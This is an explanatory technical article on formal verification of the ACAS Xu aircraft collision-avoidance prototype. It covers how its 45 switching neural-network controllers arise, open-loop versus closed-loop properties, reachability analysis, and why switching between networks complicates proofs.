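# Verifying closed-loop aircraft collision avoidance with switching neural network controllers

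## The collision avoidance system and its 45 neural networks

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and advises a manoeuvre when another aircraft threatens to come too close. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. These limits define a flat cylinder around one aircraft that the other must never enter.

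The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues list four variants in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. ACAS Xa serves large manned aircraft and advises climbs and descents. ACAS Xo handles special operations such as approaches to parallel runways, and ACAS Xp tracks other aircraft without issuing advice. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, and the version discussed here advises a remote pilot to turn.

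The advice in ACAS Xu comes from a table that is too large for the computers that regulators have certified for aircraft. Researchers therefore proposed replacing the table with neural networks, which are functions with adjustable parameters, fitted here to reproduce the table's numbers. An early research prototype has 45 small networks and runs one at a time. It has become a standard test case for methods that prove properties of neural networks. The prototype is not a certified product, and a proof or refutation about it does not automatically apply to ACAS Xu itself. The hard question is whether an aircraft that follows the prototype's advice can ever end up in an NMAC.

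### How the table comes about

The designers of ACAS X described collision avoidance as a Markov decision process (MDP) and had a computer work out the best advice in advance, rather than writing it by hand. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes this method. An MDP has states $s$ (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions $a$ (the possible advisories), and probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later under action $a$. It also has a reward $R(s,a)$, which here consists of penalties for an NMAC and for issuing any alert.

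Dynamic programming then gives every advisory in every state a score $Q(s,a)$. All scores start at zero, and the computer updates them again and again by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average of the best scores available one step later, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that the sums converge. Repeating this calculation spreads the collision penalty backward through the table. After the first round, the states in an NMAC have bad scores. After the second, so do the states from which an NMAC is likely a second later, and further rounds reach states where a turn still helps. Once the scores settle, the best advisory in each state is the one with the highest score.

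"Best" here means best on average, given an assumed model of how aircraft fly and an assumed penalty for each nuisance. Because alerts are also penalized, the optimal policy can accept a small risk of collision to reduce needless turns. So neither the table nor a perfect copy of it guarantees safety.

A state in ACAS Xu has seven components:

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | ft |
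| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | ft/s |
| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | ft/s |
| $\tau$ | time until loss of vertical separation | s |
| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory | one of five |

The first five describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, $\tau$, represents the vertical dimension as the number of seconds until the two aircraft are no longer safely apart in altitude. The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (WL and WR, turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (SL and SR, 3 degrees per second). A computer cannot store a score for every real-valued distance and angle, so the designers divided the seven dimensions into a grid. *Deep Neural Network Compression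 for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives its size as 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers. For a state between grid points, the system uses the scores at the nearest point.

The seventh input is the advice the system gave a second earlier. A system that flips from "turn left" to "turn right" and back is useless to a pilot, so the designers want to penalise reversals, and an MDP can penalise only what its state records. For a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, Julian and Kochenderfer describe penalties for reversing a turn, for strengthening or weakening one, and for declaring the conflict over while the aircraft are still on a collision course. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty of this last kind in the ACAS Xu table too. It applies when the previous advisory was a turn and both aircraft, flying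 straight on, would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Two encounters with identical geometry can therefore call for different advice, depending on the previous advice, and this memory will make the controller much harder to analyse.

### From two gigabytes to a few megabytes

Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues removed entries where neighbouring scores hardly differ, which made the table 180 times smaller but still more than 2 GB. Older avionics computers could handle a table under 120 MB, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Decision trees, an older machine-learning technique, picked the wrong advisory at over 6% of the grid points even with a 100 MB tree. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 MB and was wrong at 2.02% of the points.

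But that network was 50 times slower than a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. So the group divided the table into 45 pieces, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, and trained a separate small network on each piece. Only one small network runs for a given state, which reduced the time per advisory to 0.97 times that of a table lookup. The switching between networks began as a way to save computing time. A single large network would also have depended on the previous advisory, as one of its inputs. After the split, the previous advisory helps determine which function is used.

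Later work analyses networks that closely resemble the ones in that paper. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes networks with five inputs (the first five rows of the table above), six hidden layers with 300 units in total, or 50 per layer, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The 2018 paper uses 45 units per layer and selects the advisory with the highest score, whereas the *Reluplex* networks select the one with the lowest, so their outputs are best read as costs. Each *Reluplex* network has 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, 45 such networks take up about 2.4 MB, which is consistent with the "less than 3MB" reported in *Reluplex*.

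Each hidden layer takes the values $x_i$ of the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and replaces every negative result by zero:

$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i).$$

The last operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), makes the networks unusually well suited to exact analysis. Each unit is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we know which of the 300 units are active, the network reduces to a linear function. However, there can be up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units.

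Copying the table's scores closely is not the same as copying its advice. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can swap them. With the usual training criterion, the mean squared error, the first network kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table advises a turn. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which punishes an error much more when it could change the decision. Julian and Kochenderfer state a later version in full. Let $e$ be the network's score minus the table's score, in the convention where the highest score wins. Then the loss for one advisory is

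$$\ell = \begin{cases} c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if it is the best advisory and } e<0,\\ c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if it is another advisory and } e\ge 0,\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of advisories and $c=40$. With five advisories, scoring the best one 0.1 too low costs 17.6, while scoring it 0.1 too high costs 0.01. The factor $N-1$ makes up for there being four wrong advisories to every right one. The earlier version of the loss already raised agreement on turns to 90–94%.

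Julian and colleagues compared the table with the final set of networks in 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of an NMAC was $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ with the table and $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ with the networks, though the networks reversed their advice somewhat more often (3.1% against 2.7%). Their first set of 45 networks had done worse than the table, at $1.846 \times 10^{-4}$. Part of the improvement came from removing from the training data a penalty that the networks could not fit, then adding it back to their output. The complete system also adjusts the scores by further "online costs" before it chooses an advisory. Verification studies generally leave out these corrections and select the advisory with the network's best score, which is another reason to treat their results as applying to a prototype.

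Papers use $N_{x,y}$ for the network that corresponds to the $x$-th previous advisory (in the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR) and the $y$-th value of $\tau$. Katz and colleagues, in the Reluplex paper, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list the values of $\tau$ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give 50 instead of 40. The correct value is very probably 40, since Julian and Kochenderfer, who developed the networks, co-wrote the Reluplex paper. The difference can matter only when the aircraft are still vertically separated, because at equal altitude $\tau$ is 0 and only the five networks for that value run.

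### Two open-source relatives

Parts of ACAS X were still under development and not public in 2019, which made it hard to study how the table, the networks and the safety of the whole system are related. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore published two smaller systems in the same style, with code for every step from the MDP to the trained networks. They call these systems notional examples, inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

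VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. It has nine advisories, from "do not climb" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft per minute", and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Here $\tau$ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal rather than vertical separation, by which point they must be apart in altitude. The published networks take $\tau$, the relative altitude and the ownship's vertical rate as inputs. They omit the intruder's vertical rate because the analysis assumes the intruder is in level flight. The nine networks compress 1.22 GB of table data to 103 KB and agree with the table's advisory 94.9% of the time.

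HorizontalCAS advises turns, with the same five advisories as ACAS Xu. Both speeds are constant (200 ft/s for the ownship, 185 ft/s for the intruder), so each network has only three inputs. There are 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of $\tau$. Each advisory allows a range of turn rates: 1 to 2 degrees per second for a weak left, 2 to 4 for a strong left, and up to 1.5 in either direction for COC. Studies of ACAS Xu usually assume that COC means flying straight and that a weak turn is exactly 1.5 degrees per second. A result for one of these systems therefore does not establish the same result for another, even where the advisories have the same names.

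### What a check on a single network can show

Katz and colleagues wanted guarantees about the 45 networks that simulation could not give. They specified ten properties that a collision avoidance network should have and built a program, Reluplex, to prove or refute them. For each property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for every real-valued input in the stated range.

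Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets the equations for individual ReLUs be temporarily violated and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, with a ReLU active or inactive, only after repairing that ReLU five times. This avoids most of the $2^{300}$ combinations. For every property, the nested splits went no deeper than 69 on average.

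| Property | Claim | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$ | Distant and much slower intruder: the COC score stays below a threshold | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| $\phi_2$ | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 |
| $\phi_3$ | Intruder close ahead and approaching: COC is not the advisory | 42 | holds |
| $\phi_4$ | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: COC is not the advisory | 42 | holds |
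| $\phi_5$ | Intruder near, approaching from the left: SR | 1 | holds |
| $\phi_6$ | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | holds |
| $\phi_7$ | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| $\phi_8$ | Large vertical separation after WL: COC or WL | 1 | fails |
| $\phi_9$ | Intruder near, after WR: SL | 1 | holds |
| $\phi_{10}$ | Intruder far away, after SL: COC | 1 | holds |

Katz and colleagues judged the failures of $\phi_2$ acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure of $\phi_8$ was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, and they planned to retrain that network.

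Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition still used these ten properties. It ran the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which made 186 separate problems. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two and a half hours on average for each network on which it proved $\phi_1$.

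All ten are open-loop properties, claims about one network's output for a range of inputs at a single decision. The system is meant to satisfy a closed-loop property, that no trajectory produced by the repeated interaction of controller and aircraft enters the NMAC cylinder. A network can satisfy an open-loop property even where an NMAC is unavoidable, as all 42 networks that satisfy $\phi_3$ show. The exact input range of $\phi_3$ is a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, an intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and almost exactly head-on ($\psi \ge 3.10$), and speeds of at least 980 ft/s for the ownship and 960 ft/s for the intruder. The aircraft are then closing at more than 1,900 ft/s. They will be within 500 ft of each other in about two thirds of a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by tens of feet at most. If the aircraft are at the same altitude,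 every state in this range leads to an NMAC whatever the network advises. The range of $\phi_5$ is a distance of 250 to 400 ft with $\tau = 0$, which Bak and Tran's definition already counts as an NMAC.

Even if the ranges were better placed, satisfying every such property would not show that the system avoids collisions. For example, $\phi_3$ accepts any turn, so a controller could satisfy it at each decision by alternating between strong left and strong right, and the aircraft would fly nearly straight. Whether a turn helps depends on how the aircraft responds and what the controller advises next, and checking one network at one instant covers neither. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, which is about right, since a failure can still be informative.

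### The vocabulary of reachability

Closed-loop proofs work with sets of states instead of single trajectories. For example, suppose someone left home on foot half an hour ago and walks at no more than 6 km/h. The places where she could be by now form the *reachable set*. Working it out exactly would mean following every street and footpath, so it is much easier to draw a circle with a radius of 3 km around her house. The circle is an *over-approximation* because it contains every place she could have reached and also some she could not, such as the middle of a lake.

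We can now check whether she could be at the station. If the station lies outside the circle, she cannot be there. If it lies inside, we still don't know, since the only road may be a long detour. A method is *sound* if it is always right when it concludes "she cannot be there", and *complete* if it always settles a question that has an answer. The circle is sound but not complete. Tracing every path on an accurate map could be both, but would take far more work. Soundness also holds only for the model analysed, which in this case is a person on foot. If she took a taxi, she could be outside the circle even though there was no mistake in the reasoning.

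For collision avoidance, the question is whether two aircraft and their controller can reach the near mid-air collision (NMAC) cylinder from any encounter the analyst allows. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules behind Reluplex are sound and complete, but only for questions about a single network. Completeness means that Reluplex eventually reaches an answer, though for property $\phi_7$ it did not do so within the time limit. The program also uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, so the soundness proof covers the rules but not, strictly, every answer the program gives.

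## The control loop and how the active network is chosen

A closed-loop proof must specify exactly what happens between one advisory and the next. The controller repeats the same cycle every second. One decision from a simulated encounter that Bak and Tran print in full illustrates this cycle.

1. **Sample the state.** The controller reads the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft. Here the ownship flies at 964 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s, and they will lose vertical separation in 70 seconds.
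2. **Convert positions to a distance and two angles.** The intruder is $\rho$ = 53,264 ft away, $\theta$ = 45.2 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose. Its relative heading is $\psi$ = −91.4 degrees, so it is crossing from left to right.
3. **Normalise.** Julian and colleagues shifted and scaled the training data so that every input had a mean of zero and a range of one, and the controller has to treat its inputs the same way. For an angle spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees this means dividing by 360, which turns 45.2 degrees into 0.126.
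4. **Select the network.** The previous advisory was COC and $\tau$ is 70, which leads to $N_{1,7}$, the network for COC and $\tau = 60$.
5. **Compute the five scores.**
6. **Take the lowest.** Here that is the score for WR.
7. **Hold the turn rate.** The ownship turns right at 1.5 degrees per second until the next decision. By then WR is the previous advisory, so a different network runs, $N_{3,7}$.

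The networks cover only a limited range of inputs, which Bak and Tran take from the training data. Distances go up to 60,760 ft, ownship speeds range from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and intruder speeds range from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. If the intruder is more than 60,760 ft away, the controller issues COC.

### How the aircraft move

Bak and Tran model each aircraft as a point that moves in a plane at constant speed. A dot over a variable stands for its rate of change, and angles increase anticlockwise:

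$$\dot x_{own} = v_{own}\cos\theta_{own}, \qquad \dot y_{own} = v_{own}\sin\theta_{own}, \qquad \dot\theta_{own} = \tfrac{\pi}{180}\,u,$$

$$\dot x_{int} = v_{int}\cos\theta_{int}, \qquad \dot y_{int} = v_{int}\sin\theta_{int}, \qquad \dot\theta_{int} = 0.$$

The command $u$ is the advisory's turn rate in degrees per second, positive to the left, negative to the right and 0 for COC. It appears only in the equation for the ownship's heading, one of the six equations. The intruder flies straight regardless of the advisory.

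A turn takes a long time to have much effect. At 964 ft/s, a weak turn follows a circle with a radius of about 36,800 ft, or seven miles, and moves the aircraft only 13 ft sideways in the first second. The advisories that determine the outcome of an encounter may therefore come a minute before the aircraft meet.

The sines and cosines make these equations non-linear, but Bak and Tran get rid of them by using the components of velocity as variables instead of the headings. Let $v^x$ and $v^y$ be the components of the ownship's velocity. While the command stays fixed, $c = \pi u/180$ is a constant, and differentiating $v_{own}\cos\theta_{own}$ and $v_{own}\sin\theta_{own}$ gives

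$$\dot v^x = -c\,v^y, \qquad \dot v^y = c\,v^x.$$

The model is now linear, with four variables for each aircraft. Multiplying any state by the matrix $e^{A_c}$ advances it by exactly one second. There are five such matrices, one per turn rate, and each can advance a set of states as easily as a single state.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also assume constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They describe this as a degraded situation because the intruder does not try to avoid the ownship, and they concede that instant changes in turn rate are not quite realistic. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, provide simulation code for both this planar model and the dynamics of an F-16 fighter.

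The controller's inputs follow from the positions and headings:

$$\rho = \sqrt{(x_{int}-x_{own})^2 + (y_{int}-y_{own})^2},$$

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y_{int}-y_{own},\; x_{int}-x_{own}) - \theta_{own}, \qquad \psi = \theta_{int} - \theta_{own}.$$

The function atan2, an arctangent that takes the two differences separately, distinguishes an intruder in front from one behind. If an angle falls outside the range from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the controller adds or subtracts $2\pi$. A right turn lowers $\theta_{own}$, which raises $\psi$. In the example, $\psi$ rises from −91.41 to −89.91 degrees during the second after the WR advisory.

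### The jump in the angles

When an intruder passes directly behind the ownship, $\theta$ jumps between 180 and −180 degrees, even though the intruder moves smoothly. The relative heading $\psi$ jumps in the same way when the two aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions, as they do in every head-on encounter.

A ReLU network is a continuous function, so a small enough change in its inputs changes its scores only a little. But when the angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$, the input changes by the full width of its range, even though the encounter has hardly changed. The network's structure does not guarantee that the scores match at the two ends of the range, so how closely they match depends on training. Where they differ, the advisory can change.

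In the encounter above, $\theta$ jumps from 177.1 to −178.6 degrees between two decisions, and the advisory stays WR. In another of Bak and Tran's simulations, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right at decision 142 of a 159-second encounter, the same decision at which the intruder crosses the line behind the ownship. The aircraft then have an NMAC. Bak and Tran think the jump in $\theta$ is the likely cause, which is plausible, but one coincidence does not prove it. Giving the network both values of the angle for the same geometry and comparing the scores would test this directly.

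The HorizontalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified take the intruder's position as $x = \rho\cos\theta$ and $y = \rho\sin\theta$. They chose these coordinates to get tighter bounds on where the aircraft can go next. The coordinates also change smoothly behind the ownship, where $\theta$ jumps, but the jump in $\psi$ remains.

### Why the aircraft state is not enough

Clavière and colleagues model the cycle formally. They assume that both aircraft are at the same altitude, which leaves only the five networks for $\tau = 0$. The aircraft state $s$ then has five numbers: the intruder's position relative to the ownship (two coordinates), its relative heading, and the two speeds. The state of the whole loop is the pair $(s, u)$, where $u$ is the current command.

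A selection function $\lambda$ assigns one network to each command. If $s_j$ is the aircraft state at decision $j$ and $u_j$ the command in force, the next command is

$$u_{j+1} = \mathrm{Post}\big(F_{\lambda(u_j)}(\mathrm{Pre}(s_j))\big).$$

Pre is the pre-processing (conversion to distance and angles, then normalisation). $F_{\lambda(u_j)}$ is the function the selected network computes, and Post is the post-processing, which picks the advisory with the lowest score.

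An encounter's future depends on the command in force as well as on $s$. If two encounters have the same $s$ but the command is COC in one and SR in the other, then over the next second the ownship flies straight in the first and turns by three degrees in the other. Their next advisories also come from different networks, which may output different advisories for identical inputs.

Clavière and colleagues conclude that each starting pair $(s, u)$ has exactly one future. Between decisions the command is constant, and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a standard result on differential equations, guarantees that exactly one trajectory starts from $s$. At each decision, Pre, the network and Post are all ordinary functions, so they produce exactly one next command. The same argument then applies to each following second.

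A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with sudden switches between regimes, called modes. The closed-loop system has five modes, one per advisory. The current mode determines the ownship's turn rate and which network makes the next decision, and it can change only at a decision.

The feedback from advisory to network can produce rapid switching between modes, even though the designers penalised changes of advice. In another of Bak and Tran's simulations, also at equal altitude, the network for a previous WR advises SR. A second later the network for a previous SR advises WR, and the same exchange then happens once more. The intruder's direction changes by less than eight degrees during these four decisions. Because the geometry changes slightly each time, this does not prove that the two networks would give different advice for the same state.

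If the aircraft are at different altitudes and approaching each other vertically, $\tau$ counts down and the selection function becomes $\lambda(u_j, \tau_j)$. Julian and Kochenderfer write the countdown as part of the state update:

$$\tau \leftarrow \max(0,\, \tau - 1).$$

All 45 networks can now be used. The initial value of $\tau$ determines when all the network changes due to $\tau$ occur, but changes due to the previous advisory depend on how the encounter develops. An analysis that follows a set of states may therefore have to allow for several advisories at once.

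### When a command takes effect

Bak and Tran assume that the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, so the command computed from the state at one decision applies during the next second of flight. In the model by Clavière and colleagues, the command applies one second later. The controller samples the state at time $j$, has up to one second to compute, and applies the result from time $j+1$ to time $j+2$. Until time $j+1$, the ownship continues with the old command. This is closer to real hardware, which takes time to evaluate a network.

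When the controller first advises a turn in the example, the aircraft are closing at about 1,550 ft/s, so the one-second delay would bring them about 1,550 ft closer before the turn began. A delay usually makes a collision harder to avoid, but not always, because some advisories turn the ownship towards the intruder. A proof under one timing therefore does not carry over to the other.

If commands take effect immediately, the previous advisory only selects the network at each decision, so $s$ alone would determine the future if all five networks were identical. If commands take effect one period later, the previous advisory also sets the turn rate for the coming second, so $s$ would not be enough to determine the future even with a single network.

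Julian and Kochenderfer consider an even slower response, in which a pilot may be following any of the last few advisories, so the state must include all of them. For VerticalCAS, which has nine advisories, a three-second delay increases the number of cases to track from nine single advisories to $9^3 = 729$ possible sequences.

### Seventy-six decisions, ten networks

The example comes from an encounter that starts with the aircraft 61,019 ft apart and 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. The encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and Bak and Tran found it by searching backward from collisions.

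| Decisions | $\tau$ (s) | Network | Advisory | Distance at the first decision (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75–71 | $N_{1,8}$ | COC | 61,019 |
| 6 | 70 | $N_{1,7}$ | WR | 53,264 |
| 7–20 | 69–56 | $N_{3,7}$ | WR | 51,723 |
| 21–40 | 55–36 | $N_{3,6}$ | WR | 32,263 |
| 41–60 | 35–16 | $N_{3,5}$ | WR | 12,597 |
| 61–68 | 15–8 | $N_{3,4}$ | WR | 3,988 |
| 69 | 7 | $N_{3,3}$ | SR | 2,306 |
| 70–72 | 6–4 | $N_{5,3}$ | SR | 2,061 |
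| 73–75 | 3–1 | $N_{5,2}$ | SR | 1,144 |
| 76 | 0 | $N_{5,1}$ | SR | 498.5 |

Ten of the 45 networks run. Seven of the nine switches between them happen because $\tau$ has fallen far enough, and the other two because the advisory has changed. $N_{1,7}$ runs only once because it outputs WR, which becomes the previous advisory, so $N_{3,7}$ runs next.

By the end, the ownship has turned right through 115.5 degrees. At decision 75 the aircraft are 477 ft apart, but this is not yet an NMAC because $\tau$ is still 1. A second later they are 498.5 ft apart and have lost vertical separation, which makes it an NMAC. If both had flown straight from the start, they would have been about 56,000 ft apart at that moment.

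The advisory changes twice, first to a turn at the first network switch and then from WR to SR at the switch at $\tau = 7$. The other five scheduled switches leave it unchanged. Switching networks may have caused these changes, since Julian and colleagues observed that the region in which the controller advises strong turns shrinks as $\tau$ grows, so a sudden switch to a network for a smaller $\tau$ could well trigger an alert. But the aircraft also came 1,550 ft closer between decisions 5 and 6, so the old network might also have advised a turn at decision 6. Running $N_{1,8}$ on the state at that decision would show whether it would have.

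### Which network runs between two values of τ

There are networks for only nine values of $\tau$, so the controller needs a rule for the values in between. The switching points in the table are consistent with rounding $\tau$ to the nearest of the nine values, and to the lower one when it is halfway between two. For example, the network for 60 takes over at 70, which is halfway between 60 and 80. This matches the nearest-point lookup in the original table.

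HorizontalCAS instead rounds the time left down to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds. With 19 seconds left, it uses the network for 15 seconds, and in the last four seconds it uses the network for 0. Rounding down never overestimates the time left, whereas rounding to the nearest value can. At $\tau = 71$, the ACAS Xu simulation uses the network for 80 seconds, nine more than remain. If Bak and Tran had rounded down, $N_{1,7}$ would have been active from the first decision, and the turn might have begun earlier.

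The handovers at 55 and 35 seconds also show that the simulation itself used 50 as the sixth value of $\tau$. The correct value is more likely 40, which also appears in *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. With 40, the handovers would come five seconds later, at 50 and 30 seconds. The simulation therefore probably used the wrong network for ten of its 76 decisions, all of which produced WR. The encounter is unaffected if the right networks would also have advised WR, but a different advisory from even one of them would shift the ownship's path by far more than the 1.5 ft that separates this NMAC from a miss.

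## Why switching makes the analysis harder

A proof has to cover infinitely many encounters at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. Two encounters that begin almost identically can receive different advisories and then use different networks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call this switching the system's greatest challenge, and Bak and Tran also mention it when explaining why the system is hard to verify.

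### A controller on a line

Most of the difficulties already appear in an invented controller with one position and two advisories. The intruder stays at 0 and the ownship is at position $x$. The advisory R moves the ownship by +1 and the advisory L moves it by −1. The ownship starts somewhere in $[-0.6, 0.6]$, and a collision means $|x| < 0.5$ after the first move or any later one. The controller has three networks:

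| Previous advisory | Network outputs R if | Network outputs L if |
|---|---|---|
| none (first decision) | $x \ge 0$ | $x < 0$ |
| R | $x \ge -2$ | $x < -2$ |
| L | $x > 2$ | $x \le 2$ |

Like the ACAS Xu networks, the last two tend to repeat the previous advisory. At $x = -1$, for example, the first network outputs L, but the network used after R outputs R.

We can prove this controller safe by cutting the starting set at 0, where the first network changes its advice. The right half $[0, 0.6]$ receives R and moves to $[1, 1.6]$. The left half $[-0.6, 0)$ receives L and moves to $[-1.6, -1)$. Every position in $[1, 1.6]$ is above −2, so the network used after R outputs R again and the set moves to $[2, 2.6]$. The left half does the same in the other direction. The ownship is at least 1 away from the intruder after one step, and the distance grows by 1 with every further step, so the two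 never collide.

Now suppose we don't cut the set and instead apply both advisories to all of $[-0.6, 0.6]$, since each occurs somewhere in it. R then gives $[0.4, 1.6]$, which includes positions closer than 0.5, so the analysis reports a possible collision. This is a false alarm, because the ownship would have to start at −0.6 and receive R to reach 0.4, but the network outputs L at −0.6.

Suppose instead that we make the cut but forget which advisory led to which set. After one step we have $[1, 1.6]$, and either of the last two networks might run next. The network for a previous L outputs L for every position up to 2, which sends $[1, 1.6]$ back to $[0, 0.6]$. This is another false alarm, because every ownship in $[1, 1.6]$ got there by following R.

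### One set for each advisory

The same kind of mistake can happen with real advisories. Suppose at some moment the intruder is either ahead on the left while the ownship turns right, or ahead on the right while the ownship turns left. An analyst who stores the range of positions and the range of turn rates separately also admits the case where the intruder is on the left and the ownship turns left, towards it.

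Clavière and colleagues prevent this by working with *symbolic states*, each of which pairs a box (a range for every aircraft variable) with a single command. This preserves the link between where the aircraft are and what the ownship is doing. They point out that this is possible because there are only finitely many commands. A controller that could output any turn rate would need infinitely many pairs.

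The analyst may also have to divide the encounters by $\tau$, the time to loss of vertical separation. If the previous advisory was COC and the analyst knows only that $\tau$ is between 69 and 71 seconds, the rounding rule in Bak and Tran's simulation assigns some encounters to $N_{1,7}$ and others to $N_{1,8}$. The analyst then has to follow the two groups separately, even though they had the same previous advisory.

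### How the branches multiply

A *decision boundary* consists of the states where two advisories tie for the best score. When a set of states straddles such a boundary, more than one advisory is possible, and each leads to a different network at the next decision. With five advisories, one set can have five successors, each of which can have five of its own, so there may be $5^k$ branches after $k$ decisions. For $k = 20$, the time horizon in Clavière and colleagues' experiment, that is about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ branches, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ with the nine advisories of VerticalCAS.

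Real analyses produce far fewer branches. Every starting state has exactly one future, so it has exactly one sequence of advisories. If the calculation is exact, the branches divide the starting set into groups of encounters that share a sequence. There are only as many groups as there are sequences that occur, although a group with a complicated shape may need several sets to describe it. The controller on the line could in principle produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, different sequences in 20 steps, but only two occur.

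The designers of ACAS Xu penalised changes of advice, which should have a similar effect. If the advisory never changed more than twice in 20 decisions, at most 14,065 sequences would be possible. Nobody has shown that this limit holds, and it fails in Bak and Tran's simulation where WR and SR alternate. Still, a tendency to repeat advice can greatly reduce the number of possible sequences.

Small sets also straddle boundaries less often. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, measured this on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their network chooses among three actions. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 341,523 cells, and ReluVal, a program that bounds a network's outputs, found 344,127 possible actions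 across all the cells. Since every cell has at least one action, at most 2,604 cells, or 0.8%, have more than one.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observed that splitting makes further splitting less likely. Each split produces smaller sets, which are less likely to meet another boundary. They used the verification tool nnenum to analyze ten ACAS Xu scenarios in which the ownship's starting position was uncertain by ±5,000 ft in one direction and ±200 ft in the other. The tool could still follow every possible sequence of advisories in a reasonable time.

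But this only works if the sets shrink. In one scenario, where the intruder follows directly behind the ownship, a second tool called NNV ran out of memory when the position was uncertain in both directions, because the sets kept splitting. The group had to limit the uncertainty to ±100 ft in one direction. In the same scenario, nnenum handled a much larger starting set. The two tools also model the motion differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that precision can affect the number of branches more than the size of the starting set does. If every step adds states the aircraft can't actually reach, the sets grow back after each cut and straddle the next boundary too.

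The angle $\theta$ jumps along the line directly behind the ownship, which causes more splits. When a set of intruder positions crosses that line, nnenum splits it so that each part has angles within the permitted range, even if all the encounters in the set would receive the same advisory.

### Advisories that cannot occur

To find out which advisories are possible in a set, an analyst has to compare scores. Let $y_a(s)$ be the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, where the lowest score wins. Advisory $a$ is possible in a set $S$ if there is a state $s$ in $S$ with

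$$y_a(s) \le y_b(s) \quad \text{for every other advisory } b.$$

Checking this exactly takes a lot of computation. A faster method computes a lower and an upper bound for each score over the whole set. It rules out $a$ only if the lower bound of $y_a$ is above the upper bound of some other score. This is sound because it never rules out an advisory that can occur, but it may keep some that cannot occur.

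For example, suppose that in the controller on the line, the network for a previous R computes the score $10x$ for R and $11x + 2$ for L. R has the lower score whenever $x > -2$, as the table requires. On $[1, 1.6]$, the score for R lies between 10 and 16, and the score for L between 13 and 19.6. These ranges overlap, so the method that bounds each score separately keeps L as a possibility. It then computes that the ownship moves back to $[0, 0.6]$ and reports a collision. But L scores at least 3 more than R at every position in the set. The method misses this because separate ranges do not record that the two scores rise and fall together.

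Bounding the difference $y_L - y_R = x + 2$ directly would solve the problem here. With five advisories, this can still fail, because an advisory may score better than each of the other four somewhere in the set without scoring better than all four in any single state. Splitting the set into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds but requires more calculations.

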